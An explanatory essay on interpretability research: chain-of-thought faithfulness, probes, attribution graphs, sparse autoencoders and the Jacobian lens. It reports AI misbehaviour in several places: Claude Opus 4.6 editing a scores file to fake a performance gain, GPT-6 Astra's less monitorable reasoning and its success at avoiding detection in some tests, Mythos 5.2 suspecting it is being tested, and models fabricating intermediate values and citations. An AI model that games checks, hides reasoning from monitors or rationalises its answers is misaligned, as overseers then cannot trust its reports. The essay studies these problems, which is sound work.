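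Text that a model needs to write to reach its answer may still not describe its reasoning. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), Wang discusses experiments in which models wrote meaningless filler in place of reasoning and on some tasks kept much of the benefit. The extra tokens gave the models more room to compute, regardless of their content. A rise in accuracy after a chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the content of the chain caused the improvement.

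Wang sorts the competing accounts into three hypotheses. Reasoning may happen mainly in the written text, mainly in the activations, or it may depend mostly on how much computation the model gets, with little effect from the form that computation takes. These hypotheses predict different results when researchers hold the amount of computation fixed. If reasoning happens mainly in the text, changing the meaning of a written step should affect the answer more than changing the activations. If only the amount of computation matters, filler text should work as well as meaningful steps.

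Wang concludes that the activations are the best default and that the chain of thought gives partial access to them. Part of the evidence comes from probes, small programs that researchers train to read information from a model's activations. Probes can sometimes predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing its reasoning. A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues, which Young cites, found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that no longer affects it.

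Wang concedes that few existing experiments hold computation fixed, and that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Wang also makes an exception for tasks that require explicit steps and for software that forces the answer to depend on them. In these cases, the visible text can be part of the reasoning. For instance, a model might write a short program to compute the pooled effect, and the software might run it and insert the result into the draft. The co-author could then read how the number was calculated, but the model's reasons for choosing that statistical method would remain as uncertain as before.

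### Comparing the reasoning with the activations

Another approach leaves the text alone and intervenes in the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared what happens inside a model when it answers directly with what happens when it answers after a chain of thought. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. For each question, they listed the features that were active in both runs at the position of the answer. Then they subtracted those shared features from the direct run and measured the effect on the answer:

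Δp = P(answer, activations intact) − P(answer, shared features removed)

If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.80 normally and 0.20 without the shared features, Δp is 0.60. A large value means the concepts active after the reasoning also support the direct answer. A value near zero suggests the reasoning may be a rationalisation.

The team tested five small open models, with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, on four sets of mathematics, logic and school science questions. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other active features chosen at random, which had almost no effect. This suggests that the overlap between the two runs was more than a coincidence. But the amount of overlap did not predict its importance well. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8% more likely than cases in general to show an above-median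 effect. Larger models within a family had higher Δp overall.

When the researchers translated features into words, some of the concepts that drove an answer did not appear in the chain of thought. The hint test found the same kind of omission without examining the model's internals, but the missing cause in that test was a planted hint. The feature analysis covers only questions on which the direct answer and the reasoned answer agree. It therefore leaves out the hard problems where the chain of thought changes the result, and where written steps should matter most. Attribution graphs, which trace the features behind a single output, offer a more detailed check on stated reasoning.

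### Can a model detect its own activations?

When a model replies to a question like "Why 30%?", attention gives it access to the keys and values that its layers computed for the earlier tokens, as well as to the text. These keep traces of the original computation, and training could in principle have taught the model to report on them.

Language models have some knowledge about themselves. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can predict, to a useful degree, whether they will answer a question correctly. But this is knowledge of their competence, which a model could estimate from the topic alone, much as a student who has never studied Latin can predict a poor mark in a Latin exam.

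Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a more demanding test in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Because he knew which concept he had inserted, he could check whether the reply was correct. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, detected and named the concept in roughly a fifth of trials under the most favourable settings, and Lindsey described the ability as unreliable.

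A correct name alone would prove little, because inserting the pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply. It is more interesting when a model reports something unusual before the word has appeared in the text. Such replies suggest that activations can sometimes inform what a model writes about itself. But an artificial pattern, added at a strength the researcher chose because it worked, is much easier to detect than the many small influences that made "30" more likely than "25". Even under these good conditions, the model failed four times in five, which is a reason not to expect the reply about Drug X to rest on this ability.

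### Less readable reasoning in late 2026

Until recently, one reason to trust a chain of thought was that models had little control over what it contained. OpenAI reported this limitation in leading models in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The company welcomed the finding because a model that cannot shape its reasoning for readers cannot easily use it to mislead them.

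GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, has more of this control. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain information that incriminates the model. The news site Forkast gives controllability scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. It also links the less legible reasoning to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model repeats some of its internal processing before it writes the next token. OpenAI's overview does not offer that explanation. If it is correct, Astra can carry out more steps without writing them down, and fewer tasks would require written reasoning.

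The evidence for lower monitorability comes largely from tests in which OpenAI's staff told the model to avoid detection, and it succeeded in some of them. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. The company infers from this that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning, which fits the distinction between hard and easy problems. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls some of OpenAI's claims about what Astra cannot do unjustified, including the one about hidden reasoning. Failing to find hidden content is weaker evidence than showing that the model cannot produce it.

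*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, stated that it suspected it was being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour outside the tests harder to predict. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the company's safety documentation by the blogger thezvi, also notes stronger covert capabilities than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considers the risk low. The company combines evidence from sources including monitoring during training, outside testing and interpretability research. OpenAI also now calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading its models' reasoning.

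None of these tests involved literature reviews, and a scientist who asks about Drug X has not told the model to hide anything. The results matter to her mainly because they make the earlier findings out of date. The rates from the hint tests of 2025 and early 2026 come from models that had less control over their reasoning, so applying them to Astra or Mythos 5.2 would require new measurements.

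### What the co-author may infer

Suppose a researcher asks a model about a figure it gave, and it replies, "A randomised trial published in 2019 found a 30% reduction." She can look for the trial and cite it if she finds it and it reports 30%. But the reply itself is not evidence that the trial exists or that it influenced the figure. The newest models still make mistakes when citing sources. According to Anthropic documentation quoted by thezvi, Mythos 5.2 sometimes cited literature with only shallow relevance to the point at hand in biology exercises.

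A researcher can learn more from a chain of thought when it includes a trial's patient counts and the division that gives a figure. She can compare the counts with the publication, repeat the division, and perhaps change a number to see whether the result changes accordingly. If the chain includes a statement that the figure came from her own remark, she should take that seriously and look for an independent source.

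Reasoning that doesn't mention her remark about 30% is harder to interpret. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the remark did or did not drive the figure. If the reasoning mentions such an influence 70% of the time when it is real, and never when it is not, then the lack of a mention lowers the probability that her remark drove the figure from 50% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.50), or about 23%. If the reasoning mentions real influences only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, the probability falls only to about 43%. She does not know which rate applies to her model, her prompt and her kind of hint, so she can't rule out an influence because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

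She can reduce the doubt by running the hint test herself. She asks for the paragraph 50 times without her remark and 50 times with it. If "30" appears in 20 of the paragraphs written without the remark and 45 of those written with it, the remark had a large effect, whatever reason the model gives for the figure. If the counts are about equal, the remark probably mattered little, and she still has to find out whether the drug reduced relapse by 30%.

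## How do researchers trace the computation behind an answer?

The co-author can run the prompt with and without her remark to find out whether it affected the figure. To find out what happened in the layers between the remark and "30", she would need access to the model's activations. Researchers who study this therefore use models with public weights or work for a company that owns the weights. Some of their methods support much stronger conclusions than others.

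### Influential words and readable information

Input attribution scores each word of a prompt by its influence on the output. The simplest method is to delete one word at a time. If the probability of the output "30" falls from 0.40 to 0.10 without the word "relapse", that word gets a score of 0.30. A faster method calculates how much the model's score for "30" would change if the numbers in a word's embedding changed slightly. That rate of change can vary a lot, so a method called integrated gradients averages it over a series of steps from an altered prompt to the real one.

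Suppose the scores show that "Drug X" and "relapse" mattered most. The model may have used these words to recall the 2019 trial, or only to recognise the kind of sentence where a round percentage comes next. Both computations start from the same words, so researchers can't tell from the scores which one the model used.

Probes examine the activations instead of the prompt, but as Wang pointed out, the model may not use the information they find. For example, a researcher could train a probe to distinguish the activations for a thousand sentences about randomised trials from those for a thousand sentences about other studies. Even if the probe sorted new sentences correctly, the model might not have used study design to choose a percentage.

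### Changing an activation

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher changes an activation, lets the model finish its computation and observes the output. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a second run. For example, one prompt might contain an abstract that reports a 30% reduction, and a second prompt the same abstract with 25%. The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the second. If the model now writes "25", that activation carried enough information about the figure to change the answer.

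Patching can also target the connection between two components of a model. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, use a measure that, for a connection *e* and a single prompt *q*, comes to:

effect(*e*) = *L*(*M*(*q* | do(*e* ← *e*′))) − *L*(*M*(*q*))

*M*(*q*) is the model's run on the prompt. do(*e* ← *e*′) means that the researcher replaces the connection's normal signal with the signal it carries when the prompt lacks a key piece of information. *L* measures performance, for instance as the right token's score minus a wrong token's score. If *L* is 2.0 normally and 0.5 after the replacement, the effect is −1.5. The effects of several connections do not simply add up. When two connections carry the same information, replacing the signal on only one may change nothing, even though replacing both ruins the answer.

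Wu and Barez used approximations of these effects to look for query circuits, small parts of a model that nearly reproduce its behaviour on one prompt. They studied GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with 386,713 connections by their count. On MMLU exam questions, circuits with only 1.3% of the connections recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average. Performance is the margin by which the model prefers the correct option. For example, if the margin is 0.90 on the real question, 0.10 on a question without the key information, and 0.58 when only the circuit is working, the circuit misses the model's margin by 0.32 out of a possible 0.80, or 40%, so it recovers 60%.

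Such small circuits were hard to find. With a standard method, circuits for astronomy questions needed about 100,000 connections to do better than randomly chosen circuits. Wu and Barez noticed that when the circuit found with a question failed, one found with a paraphrase of it sometimes worked, so they generated many candidate circuits and kept the best.

A query circuit is part of the original model, so researchers don't have to check whether it is an accurate copy. But 1.3% of this model's connections is still about 5,000, and they link components that each do many unrelated jobs. From a list of them, the co-author could see where information flowed but not what the information was.

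### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Some researchers argued in 2026, however, that single neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field assumes.

A network can give each concept a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across its neurons. In a network with two neurons, for example, "medicine" could be (1, 0), "round number" (0, 1) and "clinical trial" (0.6, 0.8). The second neuron is then active for both round numbers and clinical trials, so it is hard to interpret on its own. This overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

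A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the model. It converts a list of activations *x* into activity levels for a large number of features, then adds the features' directions together to rebuild the list. In its standard form, training minimises this loss:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ, where *x̂* = Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Feature *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ, whose length is fixed at 1, and an activity *f*ᵢ, which is never negative. The rebuilt list is *x̂*, and ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² is the sum of its squared differences from the original list *x*. The number λ sets how heavily activity is penalized, and a larger λ pushes the activity of more features to zero.

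Suppose the two neurons have the values 3 and 4, and λ is 0.1. The table compares four ways of describing them.

| Active features | Rebuilt list | Squared error | Price of activity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "medicine" at 3, "round number" at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "clinical trial" at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "clinical trial" at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |
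| "round number" at 4 | (0, 4) | 9 | 0.40 | 9.40 |

The first two descriptions are equally accurate, but the one with a single feature has a lower loss. The third lowers the loss slightly further by understating that feature's activity, and no other combination of the three features has a lower loss. In real training, the directions are also unknown, and the autoencoder learns them from a very large number of activations. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

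The values (3, 4) could also have come from a combination of "medicine" and "round number". The autoencoder would still output "clinical trial", because the loss is lower for the shorter description. That output is correct only if the model's own concepts are as sparse as the method assumes. Like a probe, the autoencoder identifies what is present at one point in the model but doesn't show how one feature produces another.

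### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features led to one output on one prompt and how those features influenced each other. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the method on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024.

They began by training a network that imitates part of the model. Besides attention, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms each token's running list separately. While an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. The team used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the running list at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer *ℓ* is therefore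 a sum:

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = Σ *W*(*k*→*ℓ*) *a*(*k*), for *k* = 1 to *ℓ*

Here *a*(*k*) lists the activities of the features at layer *k*, and *W*(*k*→*ℓ*) holds the weights with which they write to layer *ℓ*. As with the autoencoder, the loss combines the squared error with a penalty on activity, but this penalty levels off for very active features, so training is less likely to understate their activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

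Next, the researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder and left attention unchanged. For the 18-layer model, the best of these replacement models chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers also grow in later ones.

To study a particular prompt, the team therefore adds back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. It also fixes the attention scores at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach that output in the same way.

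### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences.

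A program traces influence by calculating how much each feature contributes to each later one. Because attention is fixed, the total input to a feature is a simple sum of contributions. A source feature *s* with activity *a*ₛ contributes *a*ₛ × *w* to a target, where *w* is the weight between them. The table gives invented numbers for a target feature that makes "Austin" more likely as the next word.

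| Source | Activity | Weight | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 60% |
| "say a capital" | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 30% |
| "Dallas" | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Error node | | | 0.2 | 5% |

Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links, so the program prunes the graph. It multiplies the shares along every path to the output, adds up the products for the paths that start from each feature, and drops the features with little total influence. If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence through "Texas" is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the direct link. The default settings remove about nine features in ten and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand, such as those that respond to Texas.

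In the actual graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activated features for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also had a direct link to "Austin". The answer apparently came from a two-step inference and a shortcut working in parallel.

The researchers tested this finding from the replacement model by intervening in the original model, Haiku. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" although the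 prompt still said Dallas, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain.

The team named and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which made it harder to fit the story to the results. The tests are coarse, however, because they change whole groups of features at once. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that they typically used the layer where a change had the largest effect. In a broader check, they compared how much one feature was predicted to influence another with how much the second changed when they removed the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the pairs identically. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse many layers later. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin than for any single link in the full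 graph.

### Checking a model's stated reasons

Researchers can use an attribution graph to check the reason a model gives for an answer, because the graph does not depend on what the model writes about itself. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some of its features estimate the sum, while others establish that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, and the tens digit stayed correct. Commenting on Anthropic's research in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note that a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it got the result.

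In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. If a model treated the co-author's remark about 30% the same way, its chain of thought might contain patient counts chosen to produce 30%. The division would be correct, and only a comparison with the published trial would reveal the problem.

A third case concerns made-up references. Haiku has features that favour declining to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. In one example, recognising a researcher's name was enough to suppress the tendency to decline, and the model made up a paper by that researcher. The reference "(Author, 2019)" could arise in the same way. The graph cannot identify which training documents made a name familiar, so that requires other methods.

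### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal judgement about prompts they picked themselves, and they say the figure is hard to quantify. Even in the successful cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in a model that is now two years old, and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

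The method's most serious gap is that it does not explain attention. It takes the attention scores from the original run as given, so a graph can show which earlier token supplied some information but not why the model attended to that token. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits why the model attended to it, which is that it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature marks option B as correct, but not how the model recognises 1945 as the right year.

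Literature reviews written from search results probably depend heavily on this kind of copying. In the invented trial of Drug X, 60 of 200 patients (30%) on placebo relapsed, and the drug also reduced relapse by 30%. If the abstract gives both figures, a graph might show that the "30" in the draft came from the placebo rate. The draft's claim about the drug's effect would then be true by coincidence, and the same error could produce a false claim about the next drug. Knowing this would be very useful to the co-author, but the graph would not explain why the model attended to the wrong number.

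When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitals and scrambled words, Haiku refused, but the team could not trace the refusal to its origin because almost everything in the graph above the disguised words was an error node. The graphs also show only active features, so to explain the made-up paper, researchers had to ask why the features for declining were inactive. They found those features by comparing prompts about a famous name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin.

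### Models built to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

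The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one signal becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the quoted text, this step attends to the opening mark and copies its type, so the model writes the matching mark. The circuit shows why the model attended to the opening mark, which an attribution graph leaves out.

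When the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, but when they removed only the circuit, performance collapsed. Another circuit let them predict an error nobody had yet seen, which is a harder test of an explanation than fitting a known answer. The model averaged a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers therefore expected a longer list to dilute that average and lead the model to close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

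Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits in detail. Each took about a day of a researcher's time, even though the team had chosen circuits that looked simple. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run. The team expects that they will never match the most capable models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The paper reports preliminary results for a method that links a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that the sparse model can help explain it. For now, the explanations apply to small models that complete Python code, not to models that a scientist would use to write a review.

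### Turning activations into words

All the methods so far leave a person to interpret numbers or diagrams. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, called activation oracles, to do some of this interpretation. The oracles take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. One test used versions of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without revealing it, and the oracles could often name the word.

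The co-author could ask such an oracle whether the activations behind "30" were related to a trial. But the reply would also be generated text and might be a plausible guess. In the test with secret words, researchers could check the reply because they knew the right answer, whereas for Drug X they would have to confirm the oracle's reply with an intervention.

In July 2026, another group at Anthropic published a method that needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which words a given activation tends to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates an average for each layer *ℓ*:

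*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

Here *h*(*ℓ*, *t*) is the list of activations at layer *ℓ* for the token at position *t*, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list after the last layer at the same or a later position *t*′. The fraction measures how much a slight change in the first list alters the second. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts to get *J*(*ℓ*). They then multiply an activation by *J*(*ℓ*) and convert the result into scores for the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. The highest-scoring words describe the activation. The averaging is meant to pick out concepts that the model could mention in many situations, rather than the effect of an activation in one sentence.

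The team worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on other Claude models. One prompt asked Sonnet how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated such swaps on 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen substitutes. The answer that matched the substitute became the most likely in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

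Another experiment shows that being able to read information inside a model doesn't prove that the model's output depends on it. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, or continue the passage. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so only some of the tasks depended on that pattern.

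The patterns that the lens can read account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the team removed the strongest of these patterns, Sonnet could still answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when the removal was heaviest. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This supports the idea that a model can do part of the computation for multi-step problems in its chain of thought.

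Anthropic has also used the lens in audits. Its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the scores. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes this as a sign of the model's intention. The word could also simply describe what was happening in the text, and the lens alone is not enough to tell which reading is right.

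Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude, but Anthropic has released its code. In the invited commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a team doing this kind of research at Google DeepMind, replicates some of the findings on an open model.

For the co-author's question, the lens has two drawbacks. In its basic form, it covers only single-token concepts, and many drug names are longer than one token. It also gave mixed results for numbers. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the right order before the answer, 49. But when researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in an experiment, the swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the model handles small numbers outside the patterns that the lens can read, or represents them in a form that the lens does not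 detect.

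## How much of a model can these methods explain?

An attribution graph can show that a model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Before the co-author hopes for a similar explanation of "30", she needs to know how complete, unique and useful such explanations are, and she can't judge that from one striking example. Completeness is how much of the behaviour an explanation covers. Uniqueness means that no different explanation fits the same evidence equally well. Usefulness is what people can do with the explanation, such as predict the model's response to a new prompt or do a job better than they could with a simpler tool. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another.

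### What the explanations leave out

Completeness is easiest to measure for a narrow behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They measured the margin *m*, the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. First they kept only a small circuit of neurons working and held everything else at its average activity. Then they held only the circuit at its average.

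kept by the circuit = (*m*(circuit only) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

left without it = (*m*(all but the circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

Suppose the margin is 2.0 for the whole model, 0.2 for nothing (every component at its average), 1.8 for the circuit alone and 0.3 for everything but the circuit. After subtracting the 0.2 from each, the circuit alone keeps 1.6/1.8, or 89%, of the behaviour, and everything else keeps 0.1/1.8, or 6%. A perfect circuit would score 100% and 0%. Arora and colleagues came close to those scores with a circuit of about 200 neurons, on sentences they had not used to find it.

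That is an impressive result about one grammatical choice in sentences built from templates. A paragraph about Drug X contains a hundred or more token choices, most with many plausible candidates instead of two.

Unlike neurons, which are part of the model, autoencoder features only approximate it and leave an error term that nobody can interpret. In their comparison, Arora and colleagues followed the usual procedure of including the error term in a feature circuit whenever its influence was large enough. A feature circuit can therefore score well partly because of this uninterpretable term.

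The size of the error is a poor guide to how much behaviour the features leave unexplained. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, but its features did not necessarily explain 78.3% of Haiku's behaviour. The error measures distances between lists of numbers, and a small part of a list can decide an answer. In the Drug X example, "30" scored 1.39 and "25" scored 1.10, so a contribution of 0.3 in the error term would be enough to reverse their order.

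Better autoencoders have reduced the error but have not eliminated it. Chris Olah, a pioneer of this research who now works at Anthropic, once warned that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

### Two circuits for the same answer

Even an explanation that covers all of a behaviour may not be the only one that does. For example, a small model could have two routes to the figure in the review. The abstract route is active when a search result reports a 30% reduction, and the remark route is active when the co-author has mentioned 30% herself. If the prompt contains both the abstract and her remark, both routes are active, but together they give "30" a margin of no more than 2 over "25", which either route gives alone.

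| Working parts of the model | Margin of "30" over "25" |
|---|---|
| Both routes | 2 |
| Abstract route only | 2 |
| Remark route only | 2 |
| Neither route | 0 |

A researcher who finds the route through the abstract will report that the model took the figure from the trial, while a colleague who finds the route through the co-author's remark will report that the model repeated what it was told there. Both circuits keep 100% of the margin and are the same size, so that score gives no reason to prefer either one.

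Switching each circuit off exposes the problem, since the margin stays at 2 when only one route is gone. A careful researcher would then report both routes, but two accounts of how they work together would remain. The model may follow the abstract and use the remark only if there is no abstract, or it may do the reverse. Both accounts fit every row of the table. A researcher can distinguish them by running a prompt in which the abstract gives 25% and the remark gives 30%. The model would write "25" on the first account and "30" on the second. A real model, though, has far more parts and possible prompts than anyone can test, so an explanation that has passed every test so far may still have an untested alternative.

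Autoencoders add an ambiguity of their own, because the features they find can depend on how they are trained. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, cite several studies in which changing the random starting values or the number of features allowed produced materially different features from the same activations. Most researchers treat this as a tuning problem. Dhor and Chen argue that the cause is the loss itself, which rewards a short and accurate description of one layer's activations, regardless of how the model produced them or what later layers do with them.

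They looked for a property of the model that does not depend on such choices. Treating the layers as steps in time, they described how patterns in the activations change from one layer to the next, which gives a set of numbers called a spectrum. Under the paper's assumptions, the spectrum is such a property, and they prove that the error in estimating it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the samples halves the error. For Qwen3-8B-Base, one of the three models they tested, the error followed that rate closely.

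But the spectrum is hard to read. The patterns that go with it were worse at predicting the effects of removing parts of the model than principal components, a much older statistical method. Dhor and Chen therefore call the spectrum a fingerprint of the model rather than an explanation. The co-author could perhaps use it to tell two models apart, but it would not help her with "30".

### The cost of searching

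The invented model also shows why circuits are hard to find. A program that removes one part at a time would miss both routes, so it would have to try pairs. Wu and Barez counted 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which make about 75 billion pairs. If three routes led to the same answer, the program would have to search through triples. There are 2^386,713 possible circuits of any size, a number with more than 116,000 digits.

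A clever algorithm can sometimes avoid such a search, but this too has limits. In 2024, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable for simple networks. This means that, on standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. They also found more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently. Their intractability proofs concern the worst case, so they don't establish how hard the problem is for the networks people actually train.

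In practice, researchers take shortcuts. Arora and colleagues estimated the influence of every neuron and kept those with the highest estimates. Integrated gradients needed ten passes back through the layers for each estimate, while a newer method called RelP needed one and usually found better circuits. Such shortcuts can find a circuit that works, which researchers can confirm by running the original model, but they do not guarantee that the circuit is the smallest or the only one.

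### Features against simpler tools

Some people may want to use an explanation even if it is not complete or unique. Suppose a publisher wants software that flags numbers a model has copied from the user's remark. With a thousand labelled examples, an engineer could train a probe directly on the model's activations. She could also run the activations through an autoencoder and train a detector on its features, hoping that these are closer to the relevant concepts and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

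In early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared simple probes with detectors built on autoencoder features for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes did better, including on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training examples, where the team had hoped features would help most. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The notes to an episode of the podcast Latent Space describe the same pattern in commercial uses, where features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting made-up statements, harmful intent and personal data. Part of the reason may be that a detector that uses only features loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

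The labels researchers give to features can also be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's guide to the field, gives the example of a feature labelled "God". The feature could also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to religion.

The comparison is narrow, because a probe finds only what someone has already thought of and labelled, while a list of features can suggest a cause that nobody was looking for. Some explanations have also passed the harder test of predicting something new. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did so, but only in a small model built to be simple.

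By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, as Smith and seven colleagues describe in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks practical safety problems that it is well placed to solve and measures its progress by experiment.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

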